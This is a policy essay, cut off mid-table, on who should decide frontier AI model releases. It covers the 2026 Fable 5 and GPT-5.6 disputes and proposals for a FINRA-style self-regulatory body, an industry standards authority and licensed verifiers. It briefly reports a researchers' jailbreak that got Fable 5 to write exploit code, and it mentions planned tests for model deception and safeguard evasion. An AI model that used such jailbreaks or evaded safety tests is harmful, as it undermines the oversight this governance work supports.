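# Could an Independent Body Decide When Frontier AI Models Are Released?

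## What a release decision is and who makes it now

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build them. Laws and policy proposals distinguish them from other models by training compute, spending or test results. A release decision is the choice of whether, when, to whom and with what safeguards to make such a model available. In the United States, the developer makes this decision, and no federal rule requires it to ask permission first. In June 2026, however, the government forced one company to withdraw a model three days after launch and persuaded another to hold one back.

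Those two episodes strengthened the case for having a body that is neither a developer nor a government make the decision, or at least share it. Supporters disagree about what kind of body that should be, and critics doubt that a private body could refuse a release and enforce the refusal. The answers depend largely on which decision they mean, because a model goes through several before it reaches the public.

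### Stages of release

A developer's own staff use a new model first, to test it, write code and help with research. Selected customers usually get access next, and then the model becomes generally available through an app or a programming interface. Some developers also publish the model's weights (its trained numerical parameters), which anyone can then download and run. Such a model is called an open-weight model.

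A developer can reverse most of these steps. As long as the model runs on servers that the company or its cloud partners control, the company can shut off access. Anthropic did so on June 12, 2026, with a model that, by the company's own account, had reached hundreds of millions of people. Withdrawal stops further use, but it cannot undo what users have already done. Somebody who found a flaw in a bank's software with the model's help last week still knows about it. A developer cannot reverse a decision to publish a model's weights, because nobody can stop further use once the weights are public.

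Internal use is reversible too, but outsiders see very little of it. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview, the model that set off the events of 2026, from February 24, six weeks before the company announced it. Even the release date can be disputed. Anthropic's own rules require it to publish a discussion of the risks when it releases a significantly more capable model, and it treated April 7, when it announced the model, as the deployment date. A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, argues that the company did not publish this discussion when its rules required. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), mentions that many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. An outside body with power over "release" would need to know which of these steps its power covers.

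### Four separate jobs

Controlling releases involves four jobs, which proposals often merge. The first is to set the standard for how much risk, and of what kind, is too much. The second is to test the model. The third is to decide, given the results, whether the release goes ahead, and the fourth is to enforce a refusal on a company that does not want to comply.

One organization does not have to do all four. In American drug regulation, the manufacturer runs the clinical trials, while the Food and Drug Administration writes the rules for them and decides whether the drug may be sold. In AI, a nonprofit may be excellent at testing models but have no power to stop their release, while an agency that can stop any release may have to accept test results without checking them. A release veto is the power to stop or delay a release. An organization that only tests or advises does not have one,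 even if developers take its findings seriously.

### Developers and the overseers they created

The leading companies do the first three jobs largely in-house. Each publishes a safety framework, a set of rules for assessing and reducing severe risks from its models. OpenAI applied its Preparedness Framework to GPT-5.6 Sol, its strongest model in June 2026. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that in tests involving the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. It therefore stayed below the framework's "Cyber Critical" threshold. OpenAI said such thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model, and cited this uncertainty as one reason for stronger safeguards and a phased release.

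Anthropic's written rules had even less influence on its decision about Mythos Preview. In the system card, the technical report that came with the model, Anthropic attributed its decision against general release to the model's large increase in capabilities. Its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction. Executives at both companies were more cautious than their published rules demanded. That is to their credit, but an outsider could not have predicted their decisions by reading the rules, and nothing stops a later executive from using the same discretion to be less cautious. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) objects on this ground to any safety regime that depends on which chief executive is in charge.

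OpenAI and Anthropic have each created a body to check their executives. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which dates from 2024, is made up of directors. Company leaders brief it on safety evaluations before major releases, and it can delay a launch until they have dealt with its concerns. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a small group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. They elect some of the company's directors, and the trust is designed so that the number they elect can grow to a majority of the board. Any influence the trustees have on a particular release comes through those directors.

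Neither body counts as neutral, mainly because of how it is set up rather than who sits on it. Each company wrote its body's mandate, chose the first members and supplies the information they work from. OpenAI's committee members are directors with duties to the organization whose launches they judge, so someone who distrusts OpenAI has no obvious reason to trust them. A large enough supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders can change the Trust's terms without the trustees' consent. Neither body has authority over rivals' models, so a refusal puts only its own company at a disadvantage.

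### The disputes of 2026

On April 7 Anthropic announced that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to 11 partner organizations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic was discussing the model with US officials, but it chose which organizations got early access. The Glasswing announcement suggested that an independent third-party body might eventually be the right place for work on large cybersecurity projects, but did not suggest that such a body should make release decisions.

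On May 5 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the US Commerce Department, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their models before and after release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported more than 40 evaluations to date, including some of unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can see what the models can do when unrestricted. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued in updated form.

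CAISI's agreements are voluntary and give it no veto. Its independence is open to question. Hatheway noted that it describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government, an odd role for an independent evaluator. Politicians also have power over it. Axios reported that its previous director, a former Anthropic employee, lost the post after four days.

On June 2, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). He had put off an earlier version because he feared it would get in the way of the American lead over China, according to CBS News' *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look*. The order gave agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, with the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) deciding which models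 count as "covered frontier models". In the same period, agencies were to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before passing them to "other trusted partners". The review would therefore come before the selected-customer stage, well ahead of general release.

The NSA's threshold determines which models the government wants to review, but the order contains no test for which of them it should want stopped. It was also unclear whether the agencies could carry out the reviews. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, pointed out that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of the three bodies responsible for the testing process, had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. CAISI did have experience, but in the week after the signing, officials told it to pause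 its public reports on model reviews, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

Also that week, on June 9, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for selected partners in cyber defense. On June 12, the government used export control powers to order the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users.

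Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to both the directive's procedure and its substance. The government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and officials offered only verbal evidence. The evidence concerned a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards, that Anthropic considered narrow. The company argued that applying that standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases across the industry. It said that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts.

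The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests of its own product while the product was off the market. It also reported that CAISI's researchers had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That would be better evidence if it came from CAISI itself, which had been told not to publish.

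The government never disclosed the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* judged that the most likely basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company by letter that it needs a license. The department had used such letters fairly regularly, for example over semiconductor sales to China, but never one nearly this broad. The analysis also raised the question of why the government had singled out Anthropic. In February the Department of War had designated the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". No public evidence shows that this dispute influenced the June directive, but nobody outside the government could rule it out while the reasons were secret.

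Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and outputs. It blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. On June 26, the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again. Four days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a license, ending what Cyber Security News (2026) called an 18-day standoff. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

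By then OpenAI had its own dispute with the White House. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy had asked it to limit GPT-5.6 at first to partners that the government approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the US government had never before made such a request ahead of a launch. Its source said that the model had "Mythos-like" capability and that officials wanted to be sure of the safeguards. OpenAI had expected to stagger the release, but not to be limited to around 20 partners with government approval for each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). It complied on June 26, but said in its announcement that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users, including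 people who defend computer systems.

CAISI ran further tests with OpenAI's technical staff present in Washington, and OpenAI then made the model generally available on July 9. In Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" that led to "many changes" and called the government's technical capabilities impressive.

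In Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on the lifting of the restrictions, a source said the administration had given a green light, but a White House official said that no permission was required or granted and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". The official cited the June order as barring any mandatory licensing. The relevant section does not authorize a licensing requirement, which is narrower than barring one. Another section leaves agencies' existing powers untouched, which is how the Commerce Department could act against Anthropic ten days after the signing. The official's account also creates a practical problem for a company in OpenAI's position, because it leaves no government decision to appeal.

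People on several sides complained about this process. In July Claims Journal reported that both companies thought the government's moves were excessive for the safety issues at hand, and that the administration was considering an independent regulator modeled on FINRA, which polices US brokerage firms. David Sacks, a Trump adviser and formerly the White House's lead official on AI, had the opposite worry from the safety advocates. He said a strong new Chinese model had appeared while America was "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models.

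The framework meant to replace ad hoc decisions was ready by its August deadline, and the White House showed it to selected companies on August 4 without publishing it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either phrase. Even the developer's own employees would have limited access to the model during the 30-day review, so the framework also restricts internal use. It excludes open models, so the government reviews releases that a company could later withdraw but not open releases, which can't be withdrawn.

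Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Smaller developers objected on commercial grounds (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argued that secrecy favors the large companies that have read the rules. Some smaller companies did attend the August meeting, so access did not depend entirely on size, but a developer without an invitation could not know what requirements it would have to meet.

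More than two dozen organizations of the left and right asked for the framework to be published, in a letter that Semafor obtained. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued on September 1 for the documents and for information on which companies took part and what legal authority the framework rests on, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration then declined to produce key documents, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. The White House Accord of September 29, a set of voluntary commitments that includes outside auditors, also left the release decision with the companies.

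### Five tests for a better arrangement

These complaints point to five things that a body with a say over releases would need.

Neutrality means that the body gains nothing from approving or blocking a release and treats rival developers alike. Companies fail this test when they judge their own models. A government can also fail it if it is a customer of the developers, competes with China and is in a dispute with one of the firms under review.

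Expertise means being able to tell whether a finding matters. The argument over Fable 5 was mainly about whether a jailbreak gave an attacker anything that weaker models did not, and answering that takes skilled staff, access to the model and a lot of computing power. Speed means reaching the answer while it is still useful. A few weeks can decide which company has the best model on the market. The GPT-5.6 preview lasted 13 days, and the June order allows for 30.

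A body is accountable if it gives reasons, if the losing side can appeal, and if somebody answers for its mistakes, including blocking a safe model as well as passing a dangerous one. It has authority if its refusal binds a developer that disagrees, whether through law, contract or some other pressure the developer cannot ignore.

A body that did well on all five could be credible, meaning that developers, governments and the public would each accept a decision that went against them. Accepting a decision takes more than complying with it. Anthropic complied in June while publicly disputing the grounds, and OpenAI complied while arguing that this should not become regular practice. The public had no published reasons to accept or reject.

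## An industry-funded standards body under a government supervisor

The proposal with the most powerful backers in 2026 was a self-regulatory organization (SRO), a private body that writes and enforces rules for its own industry under a government agency that can overrule it. Most of the people best able to judge frontier models work for the companies that build them, and they earn more than a government agency can pay. The government has the power to stop a release, but in June it used that power without published rules or detailed reasons. An SRO would get its money and expertise from the companies and its legal force from the government, and a board that neither controls would make the decisions.

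In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Mark Thomas (2026) points out that Congress has used this model for brokerage, futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing. In his account, Congress did so where an industry was technically complex and moved faster than a federal agency could follow, and frontier AI fits that description. Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate who has worked at the federal Office of Management and Budget, first proposed a self-regulatory organization (SRO) for AI in April 2026, before the disputes over Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

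### How FINRA and NERC work

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees US broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers and for themselves. It is a private nonprofit funded by the industry, but a firm that wants to trade with the public has to join. FINRA drafts rules and sends them to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for approval. An approved rule binds every member with the force of law. FINRA's staff examine firms and discipline those that break the rules. A firm that objects can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

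Compulsory membership gives FINRA much of its power, because a firm that dislikes a ruling cannot resign and keep trading. As a check on FINRA, the SEC can by statute "abrogate, add to, and delete from" the rules of any SRO it supervises, although Thomas notes that it rarely edits them. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, so the industry governors cannot outvote the public ones.

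The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the power grid, and in the United States the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission supervises it. Utilities followed NERC's standards voluntarily for decades. After a blackout in August 2003 cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, Congress made such standards enforceable in 2005. Advocates of an AI body hope to move from voluntary to binding rules without a disaster first. The commission can order NERC to propose a standard on a particular problem, but according to Thomas it cannot impose consequences if NERC responds inadequately. NERC also has a committee of technical experts from the industry who can report emerging risks directly to its board.

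Neither body's main job is to approve products before they go on sale, so a release veto would be a new kind of power for an SRO. The SRO would also handle more sensitive information. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* points out that no FINRA examination has ever produced information that was itself a national security asset. Tests of frontier models soon would, and a body with early access to every leading company's models would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

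### Hassabis's proposal

The best-known proposal of this kind is *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, published on July 14, 2026. It proposes a US standards body modeled on FINRA, overseen by the federal government and funded mostly by industry. The body would need enough funding to attract world-class technical staff and pay for the computing power that large-scale testing requires.

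The body would first choose benchmarks, which are standardized tests of what a model can do, and set thresholds on them. A model that met the thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", and its developer would become a "Frontier Lab". The body would update the benchmarks as models improved. It would encourage Frontier Labs to vet key staff, maintain strong cybersecurity and publish technical details of their models. Models below the thresholds, such as those from most startups and universities, would be exempt. Hassabis's thresholds would be based directly on ability, unlike a limit on training compute, but nobody could be sure whether the rules covered a model until someone ran the benchmarks on it.

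At first, frontier labs would voluntarily share models for review up to 30 days before release. The standards body would work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories on tests relevant to national security. The tests would measure a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and could check for deception and attempts to get around safeguards.

Hassabis wrote that once the testing protocol had proved "effective and robust", a formal requirement could quickly follow, and a frontier model would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the US market. This would turn an advisory review into a veto over release. Hassabis did not say who would decide that the protocol was ready, what score would count as a pass or how a developer could contest a failure. The requirement would apply to deployment in the market, so a company could apparently keep using a model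 internally after it failed.

The companies would also help write the early tests. Developers who know the questions can train a model to do well on them without making it safer, a problem known as overfitting. Hassabis therefore wants the body to develop the expertise to write held-out tests, which developers do not see in advance. It would update its evaluations perhaps every quarter and retire those that no longer distinguished between models. Until it had its own tests, a pass would partly reflect the companies' view of what was worth testing.

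In an emergency, Hassabis would let the body coordinate a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs. Rivals that agreed to slow down together would normally risk violating antitrust law. The rules could also cover foreign and open-weight models. Hassabis expects developers to work with the body on serious weaknesses found after release, but by then it would usually be too late for open-weight models.

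In the interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, Hassabis said he wanted the body running "before year-end". He wanted its board to have an independent majority that included winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. He had spent months briefing the administration, European officials and the heads of rival companies. Microsoft's Satya Nadella, OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk praised the plan, Claims Journal reported. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wanted binding rules but preferred an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could itself block unsafe models.

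### Google's FARO and the Bessent plan

Google had already proposed a body modeled on FINRA, called FARO, in a June white paper. Thomas reports that the company, like Hassabis, wanted the rules to cover foreign models. In the long term, it favored reciprocity, with each country testing its own firms' models and recognizing other countries' approvals. Developers would not have to repeat the tests in every market, but the US government would have to trust foreign testers' judgment about models that Americans would use. It is hard to imagine the government trusting a Chinese cyber evaluation in this way.

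Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan inside the administration. The new regulator would report to the SEC, according to Claims Journal, which carried the story. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing the proposal, and President Trump had not yet seen it. Wall Street firms worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks would join technology companies in setting the standards. This would give likely victims of a bad release a say, although banks are also large customers of AI companies.

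The reports left open what assessments the body would make, who would fund it and what the SEC would do. Thomas thinks the SEC has unmatched experience supervising SROs, but lacks the technical staff and security clearances to judge a model's cyber or biological dangers. If the SEC heard an appeal over a failed cyber test, it would probably have to defer to the SRO or borrow experts from another agency.

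### Thomas's design

Thomas supplied much of the detail that these plans lacked. He would have Congress make membership compulsory for anyone maintaining a model trained with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training. He concedes that this threshold measures the scale of training rather than ability, so an efficient developer could build a dangerous model below it. The government supervisor would therefore update the threshold and eventually replace it with a capability test. It could also designate individual companies that had plainly arranged their business to avoid the rules. Thomas would not leave the threshold to the SRO, because existing members could set it to suit themselves.

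Thomas would build the supervisor on CAISI's testing of unreleased models. He would move that work out of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a nonregulatory agency, but keep it in the Commerce Department. The supervisor would approve the SRO's rules and budget, hear appeals and punish the SRO if it neglected its duties. Because the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, Thomas relies on the SRO's board for independence.

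Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. Following FINRA, Thomas defines independence as having no material business relationship with a member company. Member developers would elect the industry governors together, because a seat for each company would make it easier for one firm to push rules that mainly hurt its rivals. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. Thomas wants governors with judgment and experience of adversarial oversight, closer to activist investors than to the eminent scientists Hassabis has in mind. The governors would approve rules and settle disputes, and specialist staff would do the drafting and testing.

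A new independent governor would need a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the independent governors already in office. On a board the size of FINRA's, a candidate would need at least six of the ten industry votes and seven of the twelve independent ones. The supervisor could veto the winner. This procedure should keep out people whom either side regards as the other's ally. However, it also lets five industry governors block any candidate they find too strict, and they could do so for years without breaking a rule. The first independent governors cannot be chosen this way, so Congress would have to name them or set up a selection committee.

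Thomas also worries that an SRO would write one set of rules, enough to satisfy the statute, and then stop. He would let the supervisor demand a rule on a given subject by a deadline and write its own if the SRO's response was inadequate. This combines the energy commission's power to ask for a standard with the SEC's power to change one. Companies would rather draft a rule themselves than have officials do it, so the threat should usually be enough to get an adequate rule from the SRO. Every rule would also need the supervisor's approval, partly because of private nondelegation, the constitutional limit on handing government power to private bodies. Thomas would confine the supervisor's edits to the SRO's subject matter, require it to give reasons and let courts review disputes, to stop a politically motivated supervisor from taking over the drafting.

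Thomas's SRO would keep the staff who examine companies separate from the technical staff who design the tests. Examiners would look at the whole life of a model, from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. Models for internal use would also have to pass, which Hassabis's market requirement does not cover. The examiners would be full-time employees of the SRO, and Thomas puts the going rate for a good AI engineer at about $1 million a year. Developers could lend staff to the committees that draft the rules. They would also appoint safety officers, who might need an SRO license to sign off on evaluations. A safety officer overruled by the company could then turn to an outside professional body, as an actuary can.

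A levy on companies that provide computing power would pay for all this. They would pass the cost on to their customers, so users of foreign and open-weight models on US infrastructure would contribute too. No single developer could threaten to withhold the SRO's income. Congress would set upper and lower limits on the levy as a share of spending on compute. The levy would not fully separate the SRO's funding from developers, because Google both develops frontier models and sells computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations proposal would go further, keeping all AI company money out of the work of defining what "safe" and "tested" mean and having companies pay for shared testing tools instead.

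Foreign companies would have to follow the rules but would have no vote on them. Cloud providers could offer a closed foreign model only after the SRO had certified the US version. For open-weight models, the supervisor would keep a registry of versions that had passed publicly funded tests, and a company deploying one would attest that it had not weakened the safeguards. Thomas admits that a determined individual could still get hold of a foreign model. He expects the rules to work better on businesses, which account for most use and, in his view, much of the risk.

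### A contested release under Thomas's rules

Suppose a developer has finished a new model and wants its own programmers to start using it. The model is above the compute threshold, so it must pass the SRO's tests first. The SRO's technical staff have written a cyber test under a rule the supervisor approved months earlier. Examiners run the test, get around the model's safeguards and have it write working attack code, so they record a failure. The developer replies, as Anthropic did over Fable 5, that weaker models already on the market can write the same code.

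The two sides would first try to settle. Thomas wants this stage to fix the problem rather than punish the company. The developer might train a better classifier, as Anthropic did in June, and submit the model again. If the result was borderline, the SRO could order extra testing. Thomas expects most disputes to end here and formal rulings to be rare.

If the developer still thought the test was wrong, it could ask for a formal ruling and, if it lost, appeal to the board. Some of the industry governors might work for rivals that would profit from a delay, but on a board the size of FINRA's, all ten voting together would still need two independent votes for a majority. A developer that lost that appeal could go to the supervisor and finally to a federal court. Major cases, such as suspending a model after release or imposing a large fine, would normally go to the supervisor from the start.

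Unlike in June, the developer would know the rule in advance, see what it had failed and have somewhere to appeal. But Thomas does not set deadlines for the stages or say whether a model could be used during an appeal. Since a model must pass before deployment, it would presumably remain unreleased. A federal case can easily outlast a model's time at the frontier, so a company might accept a demand it considered mistaken in order to release its product. Most releases would then be decided at the settlement stage, and the right of appeal would mainly limit what examiners demanded.

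Thomas would put the supervisor in the Commerce Department, which forced Fable 5 off the market. Unless Congress also limited the department's use of export controls, officials could still block a model that had passed every test. Congress could include that limit in the same law, but Thomas's article does not propose it.

### Objections from the White House and its allies

David Sacks, the Trump adviser, feared that any voluntary review would become compulsory. Tech Policy Press reported that he still worried about this in May, after officials had rewritten the draft order on model testing to forbid mandatory licensing. Hassabis's plan gives him good reason to worry, since it is openly designed to become compulsory. Supporters can reply that the requirement would begin only after the tests had been shown to work. Thomas responds to the fear by arguing that companies can face government intervention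 even without a regulator. The government stopped Fable 5 without any licensing law, and he expects more improvised interventions if nothing replaces them.

Trump was more concerned about the American lead over China. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that this was why he postponed that order in May. Hassabis would reply that a Chinese frontier model would face the same test before it could enter the US market. This would protect American companies from untested competitors at home, but in other countries a Chinese company could release a model at once while its American rival waited up to 30 days. That delay matters more when competitors are close, and in July a Chinese company, Moonshot, unveiled a model that rivaled more expensive American systems.

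Some critics reject a new agency because the White House would control it. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues that AI companies already have internal safety systems and need independent standards and audits. Thomas shares the worry about political control, so he would bar the president from removing the SRO's governors. But the government supervisor in his proposal would still be part of the executive branch, with a veto over new governors and the final say on rules.

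Others want the government to have more control. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, accepts that rulemakers need the companies' expertise but insists that the government must ultimately set the standards and make them mandatory. It points to developers that have backed away from their own safety commitments. Thomas could reasonably say that the government supervisor he proposes meets this demand, since no rule would take effect without its approval.

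Thomas also concedes that an SRO may not be necessary. Congress could in principle let an ordinary agency pay $1 million salaries, collect a levy and skip the usual rulemaking delays. He says Congress has never given an agency all of these advantages but has repeatedly given them to SROs. This argument relies on Congress's past behavior, and it weakens if Congress will not pass an SRO law either.

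### A Standards Authority without a supervisor

The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* described a draft order, circulating among administration officials, that called for a self-regulatory organization (SRO) for companies with state-of-the-art models. The draft did not win enough support within the administration. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had wanted federal oversight but instead planned a body of their own, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

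The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies began their discussions before Amodei's public call in September for AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. On September 14, Gold's *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (2026) noted that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had reportedly advised Trump against the idea. OpenAI confirmed the work the next day, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

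By late September the planned body was provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. A Chinese financial news report, 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), added that the working group was still debating whether the Authority should test models itself, as CAISI does now. The companies had reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser until June, about becoming chief executive. He would bring useful contacts in Washington, but he would lack the distance from government and industry that Thomas wants independent governors to have.

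None of these reports described the Authority as having a release veto or specified its enforcement powers. It could still be useful because three of the leading developers could agree on common tests, making it harder for one of them to choose the tests its own model passes most easily. They could also start without waiting for Congress, and no politician could order the Authority to approve a favored company's model or punish a disfavored one.

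Without the supervisor, however, the Authority would lose most of what makes FINRA effective. Nobody would have to join, and a member facing a costly refusal could leave. Meta, whose chief executive opposed the plan, could stay out. If the Authority wrote weak rules, no agency could demand better ones or write its own. A developer that lost a dispute could not appeal to the government, and neither could members of the public who thought the Authority had been too lenient. Foreign companies would have no reason to submit their models. The members would also be rivals agreeing on when to sell their products, without the antitrust exemption that Thomas wants Congress to provide.

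In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, says that outside testers cannot change companies' behavior on their own. Among other things, someone has to require companies to fix the faults the testers find. The law would do that under a supervised SRO, whereas under the Authority, fixes would depend on what the members had promised one another and whether they kept those promises when a valuable release was at stake.

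Thomas had suggested a way to keep some supervision without new legislation. The president could use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government organize industry for national defense, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers and protect participants from antitrust liability. CAISI would approve the resulting test guidelines, and federal agencies could buy only from companies that followed them. But the plan needs a willing president, and the draft order had stalled inside the administration.

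By early December there was no public report that the Authority had launched. The administration had settled on the voluntary commitments in its September accord. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed the accord as in many ways a positive step and a path toward self-regulation. Six companies signed: Meta, Nvidia, SpaceX and the three behind the Authority. They agreed to hire external auditors by December 31 and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls in place a month later, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. If both timetables hold, the companies may choose their auditors before the body meant to certify auditors exists.

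## Licensed private verifiers that compete for the work

A self-regulatory organization would have no competitors, so if it wrote poor tests, every developer would take them and none could hire a better tester. In April 2023 Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at the University of Toronto, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government would set the outcome it wanted, such as a limit on some risk. Government-licensed private regulators would compete to find the best way of achieving it, and developers would have to buy regulatory services from one of them. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, sees this proposal as a forerunner of the most detailed AI safety bill of 2026.

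Under this scheme, officials would only have to judge whether a regulator's clients were keeping a risk below the limit, such as the risk that a model could help someone build a biological weapon. They would not need to know the best way to test for it. That works well for harms that happen often, because officials can count them. But a catastrophe may happen only once or never, so officials would still have to judge the regulators' methods.

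### From a voluntary seal to a federal bill

Fathom, a nonprofit policy organization, turned the idea into a proposal legislators could adopt. Its *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* grew out of the debate in Congress over whether to freeze state AI laws for ten years. Under the plan, a state or the federal government would set safety goals and authorize expert bodies, independent of both industry and government, to work out how to measure whether a company had met them. Fathom calls these bodies independent verification organizations (IVOs). A company that passed would get a seal of approval, and a state could add some protection from lawsuits. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, took a similar approach and offered certified developers a defense in some injury suits.

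Fathom made one large change to regulatory markets by making participation voluntary. Hadfield and Clark wanted to require developers to buy the service. Under Fathom's plan, a seal could help a company sell to cautious customers such as hospitals, but a developer that expected to fail could release its model without one. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* kept the voluntary design in 2026, with companies choosing to "opt in" in return for a trusted signal and legal clarity. Fathom, the plan's main promoter, states that philanthropists fund it and that it takes no money from corporations, including the AI developers that would be the verifiers' customers.

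Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* required a legislative commission to study whether a framework for IVOs would be feasible and to report by November 1, 2026. If the commission favored a framework, it also had to consider whether the state could license IVOs and which agency would run the scheme. The study concerns injuries and property damage from AI used in Virginia, so it is more about ordinary product safety than about frontier models.

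In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) included IVOs in a discussion draft of a federal bill called the Great American AI Act. The nearly 300-page draft would have overridden many state laws on AI development. King reports that more than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing this preemption. The Institute for Law and AI said in a commentary that Congress should not pass the draft as written, but that a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

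The two sponsors cut the draft down and introduced it on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act. That day, Fathom (2026) welcomed it as the most complete federal framework yet for independent verification, even though the bill makes verification compulsory for the largest developers. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI had called the earlier draft "net-negative as written", but King quotes him describing the new one as "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

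### Which developers need an IVO

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) places developers in three tiers, and each tier carries the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
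| Large frontier developer | Over the past three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year to check compliance; register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large frontier developer | Over the past three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Retain an IVO to assess whether the framework and safeguards are adequate |

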